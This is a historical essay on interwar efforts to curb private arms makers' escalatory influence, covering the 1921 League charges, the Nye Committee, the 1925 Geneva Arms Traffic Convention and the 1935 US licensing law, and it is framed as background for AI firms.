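# Interwar remedies for private arms influence and their analogues for AI firms

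## What were private arms makers accused of?

Between the two world wars, many politicians and peace campaigners believed that private makers of guns, warships and explosives pushed governments towards rearmament, and so towards war. Governments tried or debated remedies including export permits, published figures on arms sales, embargoes, limits on profit and state ownership of the factories. That history bears on whether the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models push states into a faster contest with rival states, and on what governments could do about it.

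### The firms and the Covenant

Four European companies were central to the arms trade: Krupp in Germany, Vickers in Britain, Schneider in France and Škoda in Austria-Hungary. All four were major makers and exporters of arms by 1904, according to the historian Jonathan Grant in *Between Depression and Disarmament*. They grew enormously during the First World War. Krupp, already the largest arms firm in the world, took on another 40,000 workers. Škoda's workforce grew from 9,600 in 1913 to 30,000 in 1916. Vickers's works at Barrow made 19 eighteen-pounder guns in 1914 and 1,191 in 1915. In France, the war also shifted arms production from mostly public to mostly private. State arsenals employed 38,000 people on the eve of the war and private arms factories 12,500, but by 1918 private plants employed roughly 80 per cent of the country's 1.675 million arms workers.

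After the war, these firms needed new orders to keep their factories busy. In October 1918, shortly before the armistice, Sir Basil Zaharoff, the best-known arms salesman of the age, wrote a strategy letter for Vickers, which Grant quotes. He predicted that the new states of eastern Europe would arm before they did anything else, and he proposed that Vickers and its bankers offer them their first public loan to pay for the arms. Schneider bought a majority of Škoda's shares in 1919. *Fortune*'s *Arms and the Men* (1934) reported that Krupp had come to control the Swedish arms firm Bofors.

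In the American industry, by contrast, almost no firms made only weapons. The chemical company du Pont and the electrical company Westinghouse sold mostly to civilians, while Colt and the aircraft makers depended largely on military orders. The government itself made the Army's rifles and field artillery and built half of the Navy's battleships.

The recorded international arms trade was modest. Time's *Vendors of Death* gave the League of Nations' estimate as $55.2 million for 1930, up from $48 million in 1925, and called it extremely conservative. A single American naval bill of the period came to $617 million. Critics worried more about what the firms did to win orders, at home and abroad, than about how much they exported.

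The League's founding treaty, the Covenant of 1919, reflected that worry. In Article 8(5) the members agreed that the private manufacture of munitions was "open to grave objections", but the paragraph does not state what they were. It asked the League's Council, its executive body, to advise how to prevent the "evil effects" of private manufacture, with due regard to members that could not make the munitions they needed for their own safety and so had to buy them. Article 23(d) gave the League general supervision of the arms trade with countries where the common interest required control. A League document in the Qatar Digital Library's *Arms Traffic Convention* file cites both articles as the basis for the work of the Temporary Mixed Commission, which took up the subject for the League.

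### The six charges of 1921

In 1921 the commission's report supplied the list that the Covenant had left out. Lord Marley, a former junior war minister and a critic of the trade, read a summary of it to the House of Lords in December 1932, which Hansard (1932), the official record of the British Parliament, preserves. In his version, the arms firms had:

1. stirred up war scares and persuaded their own countries to adopt warlike policies, so as to increase armaments;
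2. tried to bribe government officials at home and abroad;
3. spread false reports about other countries' military and naval programmes in order to stimulate spending;
4. influenced public opinion through control of newspapers, in their own countries and in others;
5. organised international armament rings;
6. organised international trusts that raised the price of arms to governments.

Campaigners often wrongly presented these six points as the verdict of an official inquiry. When a member of Parliament called the report a condemnation, a government spokesman replied that it "merely tabulates the objections" without judging their force, according to Hansard (1926). The Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, told the Commons in Hansard (1934) that a widely sold pamphlet had turned the considerations on one side into conclusions and left out those on the other. He said he could find no reference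 in the report to any evidence. The commission had said it could not recommend either abolishing private manufacture or any particular way of controlling it. The Spectator's *Documents on the Traffic in Arms* (1935) interpreted the report in the same way.

The six charges list what people were saying about arms firms in 1921, and some of it had substance. The Spectator (1932) thought there were doubtless cases in which a government had ordered weapons because salesmen reported that another government had already done so. It also pointed to known links between French newspapers and the Comité des Forges, the steelmakers' association. The firms denied the gravest charge. At a Vickers annual meeting, the chairman, Sir Herbert Lawrence, said the picture of arms firms stirring up strife to sell more weapons was imaginative. The Spectator's *Armaments and War* was prepared to believe him about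 British companies but was much less sure that no firm anywhere created scares. Neither side could settle the matter without the firms' own correspondence.

### The Nye Committee

The correspondence became public in the United States. In 1933 and 1934 a series of exposés, the most famous of which was *Merchants of Death*, revived a controversy that had faded in the calmer mid-1920s. Grant credits these books and articles with prompting official inquiries in Washington and London. The American inquiry, by a Senate committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota, began in April 1934. Its instructions covered the firms' organisation and sales methods, whether existing laws and treaties were adequate, and whether the government should have a monopoly on arms manufacture.

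The inquiry was distinctive because it could summon witnesses, put them under oath and demand papers. Marley, who wanted the same powers for Britain's new Royal Commission on the arms trade, told the Lords in 1935 that between forty and fifty investigators had travelled to the companies and seized files before anyone could remove anything from them (Hansard). The committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses from September 1934 to February 1936, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The historian David Shorten argues in *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924* that it mainly examined the industry's part in South American wars and in the rearming of Germany, although it is popularly remembered for asking why America entered the First World War in 1917.

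The findings of the Nye Committee (1936) carry unusual weight because they rest largely on letters that company men wrote to one another without expecting them to be published. Every member of the committee also agreed to the findings, although the same senators split over whether the state should own the factories. However, several findings rest on official documents that the committee kept out of the public record, so outsiders could not check them.

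### Four channels

The charges of 1921 mix methods with results. Sorting them by channel makes it easier to compare arms makers with other industries. A channel is a route by which a firm can push a state towards faster competition.

| Channel | What the firm does | Charges of 1921 that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading fear of a rival | Plants or amplifies stories about a rival's weapons or intentions | War scares, false reports, control of newspapers |
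| Selling to both sides | Arms one state and gains a selling point with its rival | International rings |
| Obstructing agreements | Works against treaties and embargoes that would cut orders | None |
| Gaining influence inside departments | Brings officials to share the firm's interest in orders | Bribery of officials |

The table leaves out the charge that arms trusts raised prices. Overcharging costs taxpayers money, but it does not by itself make a state arm faster, and it may even mean the same budget buys fewer guns. The third row is empty because none of the six charges accused firms of wrecking treaties; the evidence for that came later.

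**Spreading fear of a rival.** While the $617 million naval bill was before Congress, the president of the Bath Iron Works, a shipyard in Maine, asked the publisher of a string of newspapers to reprint a story that raised the prospect of war with Japan. The story had first run in the *New York Herald Tribune*, which had since discredited the story's Chinese source in an editorial. The publisher played the story up, and the shipbuilder thanked him. The findings show what the shipbuilder hoped to gain but include no claim that the story changed a vote.

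The Nye Committee found an older and more elaborate case around the Washington disarmament conference of 1922. American chemical interests wanted high tariffs on grounds of national defence. News stories from London and Paris, some written by a du Pont agent under an assumed name, gave American readers the impression that Britain and France were building great poison-gas factories. Travelling salesmen used the same fear to win individual orders, telling each customer that something deadlier had come on the market and that the potential enemy was buying it or soon would.

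Private arms makers were accused of selling to both sides of a rivalry. Soon after the First World War, Chile bought a sizable battle fleet from Vickers, which alarmed Peru, Brazil and Argentina. Vickers then took the lead in sales to Chile and Argentina, while Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, took the lead in Peru and Brazil. One US administration withdrew its own Navy's offer of destroyers to Peru because the sale might encourage a war with Chile. Electric Boat sold arms to Peru even though its president, Henry Carse, wrote that the arms Peru could afford would not bring it victory over the much stronger Chile and would tend to bring the conflict to a head.

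Vickers and Electric Boat, the two firms that armed the rivals in this case, were business partners. Letters from Vickers to Electric Boat, which Marley read to the Lords, discuss sums that the British company owed the American one on submarines for the Royal Navy. When Peru and Chile later restored diplomatic relations with help from the State Department, an Electric Boat vice-president complained to his counterpart at Vickers that this "pernicious" activity had slowed Peruvian orders. A single firm could also sell to both sides. According to Colt's agent in Peru, the Vickers agent there won a huge order and then boasted to the Peruvians that he would sell Chile twice as many arms, and more modern ones. Boeing's agent in China was pleased to have sold ten aircraft to the regional government in Canton because the sale, though it angered the central government in Nanking, made that government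 keener to buy.

Arms makers could end up supplying both sides of a conflict without cunning salesmen. British firms did so in the second half of 1932, when Japan and China were in conflict over Manchuria. Marley told the Lords that in one month they supplied 40,000 machine-gun cartridges to China and 250,000 to Japan. Another peer opposed a ban on private manufacture but still found it absurd that League members were telling the two countries to stop fighting while sending them the means to continue.

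Arms makers were accused of **obstructing agreements** to limit arms. In 1927 the naval powers met at Geneva to limit their fleets. The three largest American shipyards then held Navy orders for $53.7 million worth of cruisers, much of which they stood to lose if the conference succeeded. They had an agent there, William Shearer. The conference failed, Shearer claimed the credit, and the shipbuilders kept paying him into 1929. The Navy did not deny to the committee that he had held confidential Navy Department documents while at Geneva.

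The affair became public because Shearer thought his employers had underpaid him. Marley told the Lords that Shearer had received $51,000 and sued over $255,000, which Marley described once as the total due and once as the unpaid balance. The president of the Bethlehem Steel Corporation then had to explain himself to President Hoover. According to Marley, the steel president said the companies had hired Shearer as an observer for about $25,000. But Shearer's duties also included influencing newspaper correspondents and naval officers, circulating literature to discredit American peace advocates, and lobbying in Washington for cruiser bills.

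The case establishes that shipbuilders with cruiser orders at stake hired Shearer to work against a treaty and kept him on after it failed. The claim that he wrecked the conference comes chiefly from Shearer himself, who had a reason to exaggerate because he was billing for his work. The committee found no record of any munitions company aiding a proposal to limit armaments, but it found plenty of active opposition, including lobbying over the Geneva arms traffic convention of 1925.

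**Gaining influence inside departments.** Bribery was the crude method. Almost all the American companies the committee investigated had at times paid commissions and given favours abroad that amounted to bribing foreign officials or their friends. The committee acknowledged that European firms had set the level of competition and that some American company heads apparently did not know what their agents were doing.

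At home the tie was subtler and probably stronger. The companies constantly pressed the War Department for permission to export the latest American weapons. The department usually agreed because it wanted the firms to still be in business when the next war came, and its own peacetime orders could not sustain them. On this view, exports preserved the factories at foreign expense. The committee found that the department put this aim ahead of protecting military secrets. It quoted a General Ruggles, who held that encouraging du Pont to keep making propellants was vastly more important than guarding the secrets of how to make them.

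Under this policy, the armed services often helped to develop an improvement that gave the United States a lead, and the government then gave up that lead by letting the manufacturer sell the improvement abroad to stay in business. This required no bribery or deception. Of the cases in the findings, it is the hardest to blame on bad character. It also makes any remedy difficult, because the officials best placed to police the arms firms were also the ones who most wanted them to have customers.

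Personal ties strengthened the shared interest. Marley listed the retired generals and wartime officials on the board of Vickers-Armstrongs, and other peers protested that he was smearing honourable men. The Vickers letters were harder to dismiss. In one, Sir Charles Craven, a senior figure at the company, called the Admiralty's Director of Contracts a friend who had tried to get Vickers the order for all five of the previous year's submarines. The government answered that it had found no trace of partiality, and the First Lord of the Admiralty accepted Craven's assurance that he had not meant to suggest any. In the United States, the committee found that the Navy League, a pressure group that took money from shipping companies, had worked with Navy officials to try to defeat congressmen who opposed a larger fleet.

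### What the committee did not find

However, the committee said its evidence did not show that wars had started "solely because of the activities of munitions makers and their agents". It added that wars rarely have a single cause, but that leaving self-interested companies free to frighten nations into military activity still worked against world peace. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the committee also found little support for the popular theory that the industry had conspired to draw the United States into the First World War. Historians have since come to a similar view. Grant writes that the complaint against arms makers may be right in its gist (bribery, corruption, the wish to keep factories working) but often wrong or empty in its details.

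The narrower claim, that arms makers exerted escalatory pressure, is the useful one. Escalatory pressure is anything a private firm does that makes a state more likely to speed up military or strategic competition with a rival. It doesn't require a plot or a resulting war. The Bath Iron Works exerted it by trying to revive a discredited story, and du Pont did so merely by needing customers whom the War Department was glad for it to have.

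Interwar reformers proposed three kinds of remedy. Licensing required sellers to get a government permit before supplying foreign buyers, and an embargo was its strictest form. Publicity, now called disclosure, required firms or governments to publish the facts of arms sales and arms making, and reformers hoped that exposure would restrain both. State ownership, or nationalisation, aimed to remove the profit motive by taking the factories out of private hands, and limits on profit were a milder attempt to curb that motive. The convention that governments signed at Geneva in June 1925 combined licensing and publicity.

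## What did the 1925 Geneva Arms Traffic Convention require, and why did it never take effect?

The Geneva convention of 17 June 1925 was the second attempt in six years to regulate the arms trade by treaty. It needed fourteen ratifications to take effect. By 1931 twelve states had accepted it, but of the three largest exporters, Britain and France had made their acceptance conditional on acceptance by other powers, and the United States had not ratified it.

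### The convention of 1919

The victors of the First World War had drawn up a similar agreement at Saint-Germain, near Paris, in September 1919. Viscount Cecil, a British minister who helped draft its successor, described the 1919 terms to the House of Lords (Hansard, 1925). Arms were to go only to governments, unless a government specially authorised a private buyer, and the trade was to be public. Certain parts of the world were to have almost no arms trade, a rule that extended older colonial agreements such as the Brussels Act of 1890 against the African slave trade.

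The United States signed the 1919 convention but refused to ratify it. The War Department was concerned about the American munitions industry and, in a letter the State Department later published, read the opening article as forbidding exports to any country outside the convention. On that reading, the convention would have closed a considerable part of Europe and most of South America to American manufacturers. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes advised the president not to ratify, and proposed telling the League of Nations that the United States sympathised with the aim but could not approve the terms. The United States replied to that effect in July 1922.

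Cecil blamed the convention's collapse on the American refusal, saying it was no use for four of the five producing countries to accept such an arrangement if the fifth remained free to do as it liked. But Washington pointed out in 1924 that the other four, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, had not ratified it either. The US State Department made this point in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Gibson)*, which also instructed its envoy to attend the League's meeting that July to draft a new convention. He was not to take an active part, because the department could not say whether the Senate would approve the result.

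The Temporary Mixed Commission, the League body that had listed the charges against arms makers in 1921, wrote the draft convention. Its members sat as private individuals without formal government instructions. Several governments came to resent that independence, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), and the commission wound up its work in 1924. Its draft went to a conference of governments at Geneva in May 1925.

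### What the 1925 text required

The delegates sorted weapons into five categories and set a different rule for each.

| Category | Goods | Rule for exports outside the special zones |
|---|---|---|
| I | Weapons designed only for war, such as cannon | Licence; sale to governments, with a few exceptions; quarterly trade figures |
| II | Weapons that could serve war or other purposes, such as some rifles | Licence or declaration; quarterly trade figures |
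| III | Warships | No licence; quarterly returns |
| IV | Aircraft and aircraft engines | No licence |
| V | Explosives, and weapons of no military use | No licence |

Under the convention, if Chile wanted to buy field guns from Vickers, its government would issue or approve a written order, and Vickers would apply to the British authorities for an export licence. The licence had to identify the guns and give their number or weight, the names and addresses of the exporter and the recipient, and the government that had authorised the import. The licence or an official equivalent had to accompany every consignment across the frontier. The rules appear in the Qatar Digital Library's *League of Nations, Conference for the Supervision of the International Trade* (1925).

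The convention allowed exceptions even for cannon. A manufacturer could send demonstration samples directly to its own trade representative abroad if the importing government had approved him, so travelling arms salesmen could continue to work.

The rules for Category II were looser. The buyer could be a private person, and the exporter needed either a licence or a declaration endorsed by or merely filed with the authorities. If the size or destination of a shipment suggested it was meant for war, governments were to apply the stricter Category I rules. Issuing a licence or declaration for Category II goods did not make the exporting government responsible for where they went or how anyone used them.

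Every government was to publish its foreign trade in Categories I and II within two months of the end of each quarter. The figures had to show the value of the goods and their weight or number for each country of origin or destination. Governments were also to publish quarterly returns on warships built for foreign buyers.

These rules did not require a government to refuse another government's order. Cecil told the Lords that the drafters had recognised every government's right to buy arms where it liked, and that their main purpose was to make the trade public. Whether the trade could later be controlled, he said, needed further consideration.

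Some members of the commission wanted an international authority to control licensing. Others wanted to ban arms trade between states inside the convention and states outside it, much as the 1919 convention had appeared to do. The commission rejected both of these stronger measures, and publicity was to take the place of sanctions, according to a document in the Qatar Digital Library.

### The special zones

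The convention was to restrict arms much more severely in the special zones. These covered most of Africa, Arabia and the Middle Eastern territories that Britain and France governed under League mandates, as well as the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden, the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. The drafters started from a total ban on arms imports and exports there, with special licences as the exception. An annex in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 1355/1917 Pt 6 'Arms Traffic Convention'*, a volume of British India Office papers, would have required even small coastal boats to get a special licence from the local authorities to carry arms.

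According to the catalogue of that volume, British and Indian officials wanted the zone drawn to keep Russian weapons from reaching India. If Russia joined the convention, they preferred to include every country on India's borders except Siam. If Russia stayed out, Britain might support Persia's claim to be excluded. By April 1925 it was ready to do so, hoping for strict regulation of the private arms trade from Russia to India through Persia. Officials also proposed dropping the word "prohibited" from the name of the zones to persuade Turkey and Persia to join.

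Persia's territory stayed outside the land zone, but its southern coast faced waters inside the maritime zone. The convention's drafts allowed warships, chiefly the Royal Navy's in the Persian Gulf, to stop and search certain vessels in those waters. Persia's delegates contested this at Geneva, and the conference's steering body proposed a committee of jurists to settle the Gulf's status in international law. The High Commissioner for Iraq, the senior British official there, protested at Iraq's inclusion in a zone.

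American officials had objected to the zones a year earlier. The State Department thought it obviously wrong to put sovereign states in them. It also argued that licensing made the zones unnecessary, since governments that wanted to stop shipments to a region could agree to refuse the licences. The department objected as well to a draft clause that barred other powers from arming a territory under a colonial power's "tutelage". The clause might have stopped Americans from sending arms to an oppressed people seeking independence, and the department recalled that the United States was itself "a nation born of revolution".

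Under the final text in the Qatar Digital Library volume, a colonial power could also exempt any of its overseas territories outside the special zones from the ordinary rules on licences and publicity. It still had to apply those rules to arms it sent there.

Historians have therefore written about the convention as part of the history of empire as well as of disarmament. David Stone titled his study of the League's drive to control the arms trade *Imperialism and sovereignty* (2000). Maiolo and Robson (2025), in *The League of Nations*, argue that the League's overriding purpose was to secure the leading powers' control over the world's resources, weapons and populations. Their argument covers the League as a whole and is probably too sweeping for the licensing rules, which also applied to trade between the great powers. It fits the special zones much better, because there the powers that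 ruled or patrolled a region were deciding who in it could own a gun.

### How the text became weaker

The Temporary Mixed Commission had wanted the League's Council to set up an international office to receive and publish the documents that governments issued about the arms trade. The United States would not accept supervision by a League body because it was not a member, and the White House said so in an unofficial note during the conference.

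In its 1924 instructions, the State Department suggested a compromise in which the states that joined the convention could create the office themselves, without the League's Council. The conference instead deleted the office altogether. The Swiss delegates reported the decision to their government, and the minutes of 26 May, in Dodis' *Conférence pour le contrôle du trafic des armes et des munitions* (1925), record their assessment. They wrote that the conference had accepted reasons that the American delegate Theodore Burton had mentioned but not developed, and that the system now depended entirely on the good faith of the member states, with public opinion as the only supervisor. The Swiss still supported the change, partly because it spared the League another bureau.

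The delegates also reduced what governments had to publish. Several delegations feared that details of ports and routes would help the importing country's enemies, and that full descriptions of weapons would give away trade secrets. Italy proposed publishing only export statistics. According to a conference report in the Qatar Digital Library volume, a number of countries thought the draft already required no more than that. The Swiss agreed that publishing much detail would harm legitimate commerce, and expected the large producing countries to resist handing over copies of licences or exporters' names.

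The final text put the exporter's name on the licence but left it out of the quarterly figures. The public would have learned how many rifles Britain sold to Peru in a given quarter, but not which company sold them. This was a serious loss for a remedy aimed at the conduct of private firms.

Britain led the effort to remove warships and aircraft from the licensing system. A technical committee debated the British amendment for three days and passed it by a close vote. The government argued that nobody could conceal the export of a warship, so licences would add nothing to publicity, while the accompanying searches would cause serious inconvenience. It also said that experience had shown no satisfactory way to distinguish military from civil aircraft. Lord Parmoor, a Labour peer, had opened the Lords debate by objecting that Britain should not seek an exception for naval equipment, in which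 it had a greater interest than any other country. After hearing the government's case, he called it extremely unsatisfactory.

The British argument about warships had some merit, and the quarterly returns partly met Parmoor's concern. But the convention exempted from licensing much of the trade that had most worried critics. It would not have required export licences for the fleet that Vickers sold to Chile, the American submarines that went to Chile's rivals, or Boeing's aircraft for Canton.

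American arms makers also wanted a weak text, and the Nye Committee later found that they had lobbied the American delegation. Du Pont concluded that the convention would not hamper exporters "materially". Because the United States had no system of export licences, the conference made a concession to the delegation that helped American exporters, allowing a manufacturer's declaration, with official approval, in place of a licence.

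The lobbying explains only part of the result. By March 1924 the United States had already refused to accept League supervision, for reasons unrelated to the arms industry, and Britain, Italy and Switzerland had their own reasons for cutting the text back. But Du Pont judged the outcome correctly. The convention would have required companies that sold to governments to fill in more forms, and it gave governments no new reason to refuse them permission.

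### The importers' complaint

The smaller countries had a different objection. Those that made few weapons had to buy them abroad, and the convention would make their purchases public, while the larger countries could equip their forces from their own factories without telling anyone. Cecil summarised the complaint fairly when he told the Lords that the big producers were asking to control other countries' purchases while their own production escaped publicity and control.

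Suppose one country builds 100 field guns at home and its neighbour buys 100 from abroad. The published figures would show only the neighbour's guns. Anyone who relied on them would conclude that only the neighbour was arming, and might respond by ordering more weapons. Incomplete publicity could therefore cause the kind of false alarm that reformers accused arms salesmen of spreading.

Burton said the United States would join a convention that also compelled arms-producing states to publish their production. Parmoor thought general acceptance of this offer would remove the difficulty. Cecil promised sympathetic consideration but could not say what the British government would decide.

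The offer would have required little of the Americans. Their Census Bureau already published statistics on private arms manufacture and tried to reach every establishment with annual output of at least $5,000. The bureau believed that including smaller ones would change the totals by less than 0.1 per cent. But its reports left out government factories, so even the American figures were incomplete. The federal government was also more confident of its power to collect such figures than of its power to regulate private arms factories. The State Department held that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not allow it to control mere production within the states.

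The conference did not take up the offer in the treaty itself. In Article 6, the delegates instead described the trade returns as a "preliminary" to a general system of publicity for all armaments, whatever their origin. Importing countries would have had to disclose their purchases at once and rely on the producers to disclose their own armaments later.

### Why fourteen ratifications were out of reach

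According to Time, the delegates of 45 nations were very pleased with the outcome when the conference closed. The convention was to take effect four months after France, which kept the documents, gave notice of the fourteenth ratification. Ratification was slow, especially among the countries that made arms.

An arms-producing country that ratified the convention alone would bind its manufacturers to rules that their foreign competitors escaped. The British government therefore suggested in 1926 that all the producing states take steps to ratify at the same time. By March 1927, France was the only one that had ratified. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, declined to publish the other governments' replies to the suggestion (Hansard, 1927).

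Britain then ratified on the condition that its acceptance would take effect only once nine other countries had all ratified too: Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden and the United States. A minister read out the list in Parliament in May 1930, according to Hansard.

By February 1931 eleven states had ratified the convention, and Australia, which was not an original signatory, had acceded to it. The Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, set out the terms on which they had done so (Hansard, 1931).

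| Terms of acceptance, February 1931 | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | China, Egypt, Liberia, the Netherlands, Spain, Venezuela | 6 |
| With a reservation suspending Articles 6 and 9 | Poland | 1 |
| Waiting for other powers to ratify | Australia, Britain, Denmark, France, Sweden | 5 |
| Total | | 12 |

Twelve states had accepted the convention, two short of the fourteen that Article 41 required, but only six had done so without reservation or condition. Poland's reservation removed the duty in Article 6 to publish trade figures, the part of the convention that importers most disliked. The other five acceptances were conditional. If they did not count until their conditions were met, the convention needed seven more states, even with Poland included. Article 41 did not say how to count conditional acceptances.

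Two more ratifications from small countries would not have solved the problem, even if the convention had then come into force. Britain was waiting for nine countries to ratify, and by 1931 only Spain had done so outright and Sweden conditionally. According to League figures in Time, Britain accounted for 30 per cent of the world's recorded arms exports in 1930, France for 13 per cent and America for 12 per cent. Countries that the convention did not yet bind therefore accounted for at least 55 per cent of the trade. China, which had ratified unconditionally, was the largest buyer.

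Each government's caution was reasonable, because a Belgian or Czechoslovak factory could have taken an order that a British firm lost under the new rules. The conditions also allowed a government to endorse the convention in public while doing nothing until its competitors acted. We cannot tell from a published list of ratifications whether a government was protecting its exporters or hoped never to be bound.

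In May 1930 the minister counted France's ratification as unconditional, but nine months later Henderson listed it among those that would take effect only once other states ratified. If Henderson's later and more detailed answer is right, no major arms exporter had accepted the convention without conditions.

The same conference produced a treaty that did take effect, a separate protocol against the use of gas and bacteriological weapons. It grew out of a proposal by Burton's delegation to ban exports of poison gas and condemn its use in war. The protocol came into force in February 1928 and had 146 parties in April 2025. As Zanders explains, it bound its members only towards one another, and many governments added statements to make this explicit. A state that joined early could therefore still use gas against an enemy that had not joined. The protocol also left governments free to make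 and stockpile gas. The arms convention, by contrast, would have burdened its members in peacetime, and the first states to join would have carried that burden while their competitors did not.

In May 1930 Britain tried to restart the process by proposing a conference of signatories. The proposal brought in several new ratifications, but the League's Council postponed the question until preparations for a general disarmament conference were complete. Hansard records Henderson telling the Commons in March 1931 that he would raise it again.

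The Disarmament Conference, which opened in 1932, took over the subject. In January 1933 Washington told its delegate to seek a general disarmament treaty that included the first two chapters of the 1925 text, on the categories of weapons and the rules on licences and publicity, but not the chapter on the special zones. In June 1934 the chairman of the American delegation, Norman Davis, was still asking whether the Senate might consent to the 1925 convention itself. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, he argued that ratification would create "a most favorable atmosphere" for new American proposals. The United States ratified the convention in 1935, but it still did not come into force.

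### Statistics without a treaty

The League published arms statistics anyway, since doing so did not require a treaty. It issued its first yearbook of the arms trade in 1924, before the convention existed, skipped 1925, and continued from 1926 to 1938. The secretariat invited governments to send their customs figures, and when they did not, it looked for the same figures in public sources.

The yearbooks left out military aircraft, warships and armoured vehicles, and they could not record smuggling. Some customs declarations were untruthful, and some countries stopped publishing their figures after the Disarmament Conference failed in 1934. Mehrl and Thurner (2024), in *The Interwar Period International Trade in Arms*, repeat these warnings from an analyst who used the yearbooks in 1941. They still built the part of their dataset that covers small arms and artillery entirely from the fourteen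 volumes, because no better record exists. Much of their work went into standardising weapon types, weights and currencies, which suggests that a newspaper reader of the time would have struggled to compare countries.

According to Lincove's *Data for Peace* (2018), many supporters of disarmament believed that such data could influence public opinion and national leaders and help negotiations towards a treaty. Lincove also credits the League's arms yearbooks with setting a precedent for the United Nations.

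Haakon Ikonomou's *The Administrative Anatomy of Failure* (2021) is much more critical of the League's Disarmament Section, the office that handled such work. The great powers gave it less autonomy than other parts of the secretariat, and from early on it could do little except produce information. Ikonomou argues that this information gave negotiators an unreliable basis for their work and the public unrealistic hopes. The two accounts are compatible, since a practice can fail at its original purpose and still be worth copying.

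Public opinion could supervise the trade only if people noticed the figures. When the League released its report on the 1930 trade, correspondents who were in Geneva to cover the Disarmament Conference missed it, according to Time. Closer attention to the yearbooks would have helped only partly. National totals could show that one country had supplied both sides of a quarrel, but not that a salesman had frightened each side with news of the other's order, or that a shipbuilder had paid a lobbyist to work against a naval treaty.

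### The drafts on manufacture

The 1925 convention covered the arms trade but not private manufacture, which the League's Covenant had criticised. According to Hansard (1926), a League committee had prepared a preliminary draft on manufacture by July 1926 and was revising it based on governments' replies to a questionnaire. A special commission took over the work at Geneva in March and April 1927. It produced another draft in 1929, which governments did not adopt.

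The importers' complaint recurred from one treaty to the next. Rules for private factories alone would have favored countries with large state arsenals and put those that relied on private firms at a disadvantage. The United States considered itself one of the disadvantaged countries. In 1924 the State Department had said that the country depended largely on private manufacturers in peace and war.

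By 1934 the United States was sponsoring a treaty itself. President Roosevelt told Congress that he hoped the delegates at Geneva would agree on more far-reaching supervision of the arms traffic, according to an American statement in the online archive ibiblio. The American delegation presented a text on 20 November 1934, and a committee of the Disarmament Conference discussed the subject from 14 February to 13 April 1935. The US State Department's *The Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments, Geneva* shows that the committee's remit covered the arms trade and both private and state manufacture. That breadth answered the importers' objection, but it also meant governments would have to open their own arsenals to the scrutiny they proposed for private firms.

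Washington had already told its delegate in January 1933 that any licensing system for arms factories should remain under each country's own control, according to the US State Department's *List of Papers*. The committee's work led to no treaty. In August 1935 Congress put American arms exporters under a national licensing law instead.

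## What did the US Neutrality Acts and the Munitions Control Board do?

The law that President Roosevelt signed on 31 August 1935 barred Americans from exporting arms to any side in a war between foreign states, regardless of which had attacked first. It also required arms firms to register and obtain licences, even in peacetime. The embargo would lapse after six months unless Congress renewed it, but the licensing system had no end date.

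The licensing system had started in a separate bill to control the arms trade and create the National Munitions Control Board. Representative Johnson (1935) reported on that bill to the House in July, in *National munitions act*. Papers listed in the U.S. State Department's *Cooperation with the Senate Committee Investigating the Munitions Industry* show that the department had been working with the Nye Committee on both neutrality and arms-traffic legislation since early that year.

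The administration objected mainly to the embargo. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Neutrality Acts of the 1930s*, Roosevelt signed the law reluctantly, and his Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, called it an invasion of the president's power to conduct foreign relations. When a war broke out, the president had to proclaim that a state of war existed, and the ban followed automatically, so he could not apply it only to the aggressor.

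### What arms firms had to do

The Secretary of State chaired the board, and the other members were the Secretaries of the Treasury, War, the Navy and Commerce. This gave a seat to the War Department, which had often favoured exports to keep its suppliers in business. But the board had to meet only once a year, and the State Department administered the law. Congress authorised $25,000 for the work.

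U.S. Congress' *Joint Resolution* (1935) required a company such as Colt to register with the Secretary of State before it could ship machine guns to Peru. The company had to give its name, its places of business and a list of the arms it made, imported or exported, and pay $500 for a certificate that lasted five years. It then had to apply for a licence to export the guns. It also had to keep permanent records of its foreign trade, and of what it made for export, for the Munitions Control Board to inspect. A manufacturer that sold only at home still had to register, but the record-keeping rule did not cover arms made for American buyers.

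A firm that broke these rules risked a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risked up to five years in prison. Federal agencies could not buy arms from anyone who had failed to register. Losing the government as a customer was probably the more serious threat to a company that depended on military orders.

The board had to report to Congress every year, listing everyone required to register and giving full information about the licences. Under the Geneva convention of 1925, governments would have published only national totals. American law was therefore stronger than the treaty on disclosure about individual companies, which mattered most for judging them.

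However, the law gave officials very little power to refuse a sale. It provided that licences "shall be issued" to registered firms unless the shipment would violate the Act itself, another American law or a treaty. Officials could not block a sale just because they expected it to set off an arms race. If the law had existed when Electric Boat was selling submarines to Peru, the company would have been entitled to its licences as long as Peru was at peace.

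The State Department considered this arrangement a satisfactory substitute for the treaty. In November 1937 it told the League of Nations that US law would let the country comply with practically all of the 1925 convention, and with the draft articles on arms manufacture that a committee of the Disarmament Conference had approved in April 1935. The League's *National Supervision of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938) contains the note.

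### The Chaco embargo and Curtiss-Wright

Before 1935 the president had no general power to stop arms exports to countries at war. A 1912 law let him block shipments to American countries where there was domestic violence, and in 1922 Congress extended it to countries where the United States exercised extraterritorial jurisdiction, chiefly China. In January 1933 Hull's predecessor, Henry Stimson, asked for a much broader power, which the president could use at his discretion and together with other arms-producing countries. Finch (1937), in *The United States and the Spanish Civil War*, quotes Stimson's argument that such a power would help the government settle international disputes. That April, in a letter in the ibiblio archive, Hull urged the House to pass a similar measure, but it failed.

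Congress did act on the war that Bolivia and Paraguay had been fighting since 1932 over the Chaco, a thinly populated region between them. Neither country could make its weapons in quantity. *Control of Armaments*, a New Zealand newspaper comment of June 1934, called it a grave scandal that some countries had supplied both armies, and argued that one country acting alone could not end the practice.

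Congress passed a resolution in May 1934 to address that difficulty. It let the president ban arms sales to both countries if he found that a ban might help restore peace and had first consulted the other American republics and secured their cooperation. Roosevelt issued the ban on 28 May, the day he approved the resolution. Hull had recommended it after an approach from the League committee trying to settle the dispute. In his letter to Congress, Hull wrote that Americans should no longer supply the two armies "for the sake of profits".

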